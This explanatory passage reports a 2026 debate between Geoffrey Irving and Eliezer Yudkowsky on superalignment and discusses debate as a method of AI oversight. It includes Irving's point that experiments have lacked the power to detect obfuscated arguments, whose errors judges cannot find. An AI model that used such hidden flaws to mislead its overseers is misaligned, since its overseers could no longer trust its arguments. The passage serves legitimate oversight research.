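Geoffrey Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, at a conference in August 2026. Irving was the lead author of the 2018 proposal and a co-author of the safety case sketch. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, or aligning AI systems far more capable than people, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

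They disagree about the whole task, and a reliable judge is only one part of it. The accuracy tests can't settle the disagreement, since a judge can do well on stories whether or not institutions could manage a much more capable system. Irving's optimism doesn't rest on those scores either. He and his co-authors say in their sketch that nobody can yet make a strong argument for safety this way, but that better techniques could change this.

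In an online comment, Irving also wrote that later oversight experiments, with or without debate, had lacked the statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments whose errors neither debater can find. A small test could easily miss them. If such arguments decided 1% of debates, a test with 47 questions would have about a 62% chance of including no such debate. Irving hopes to see more experiments with people, and new datasets designed to bring these arguments out.
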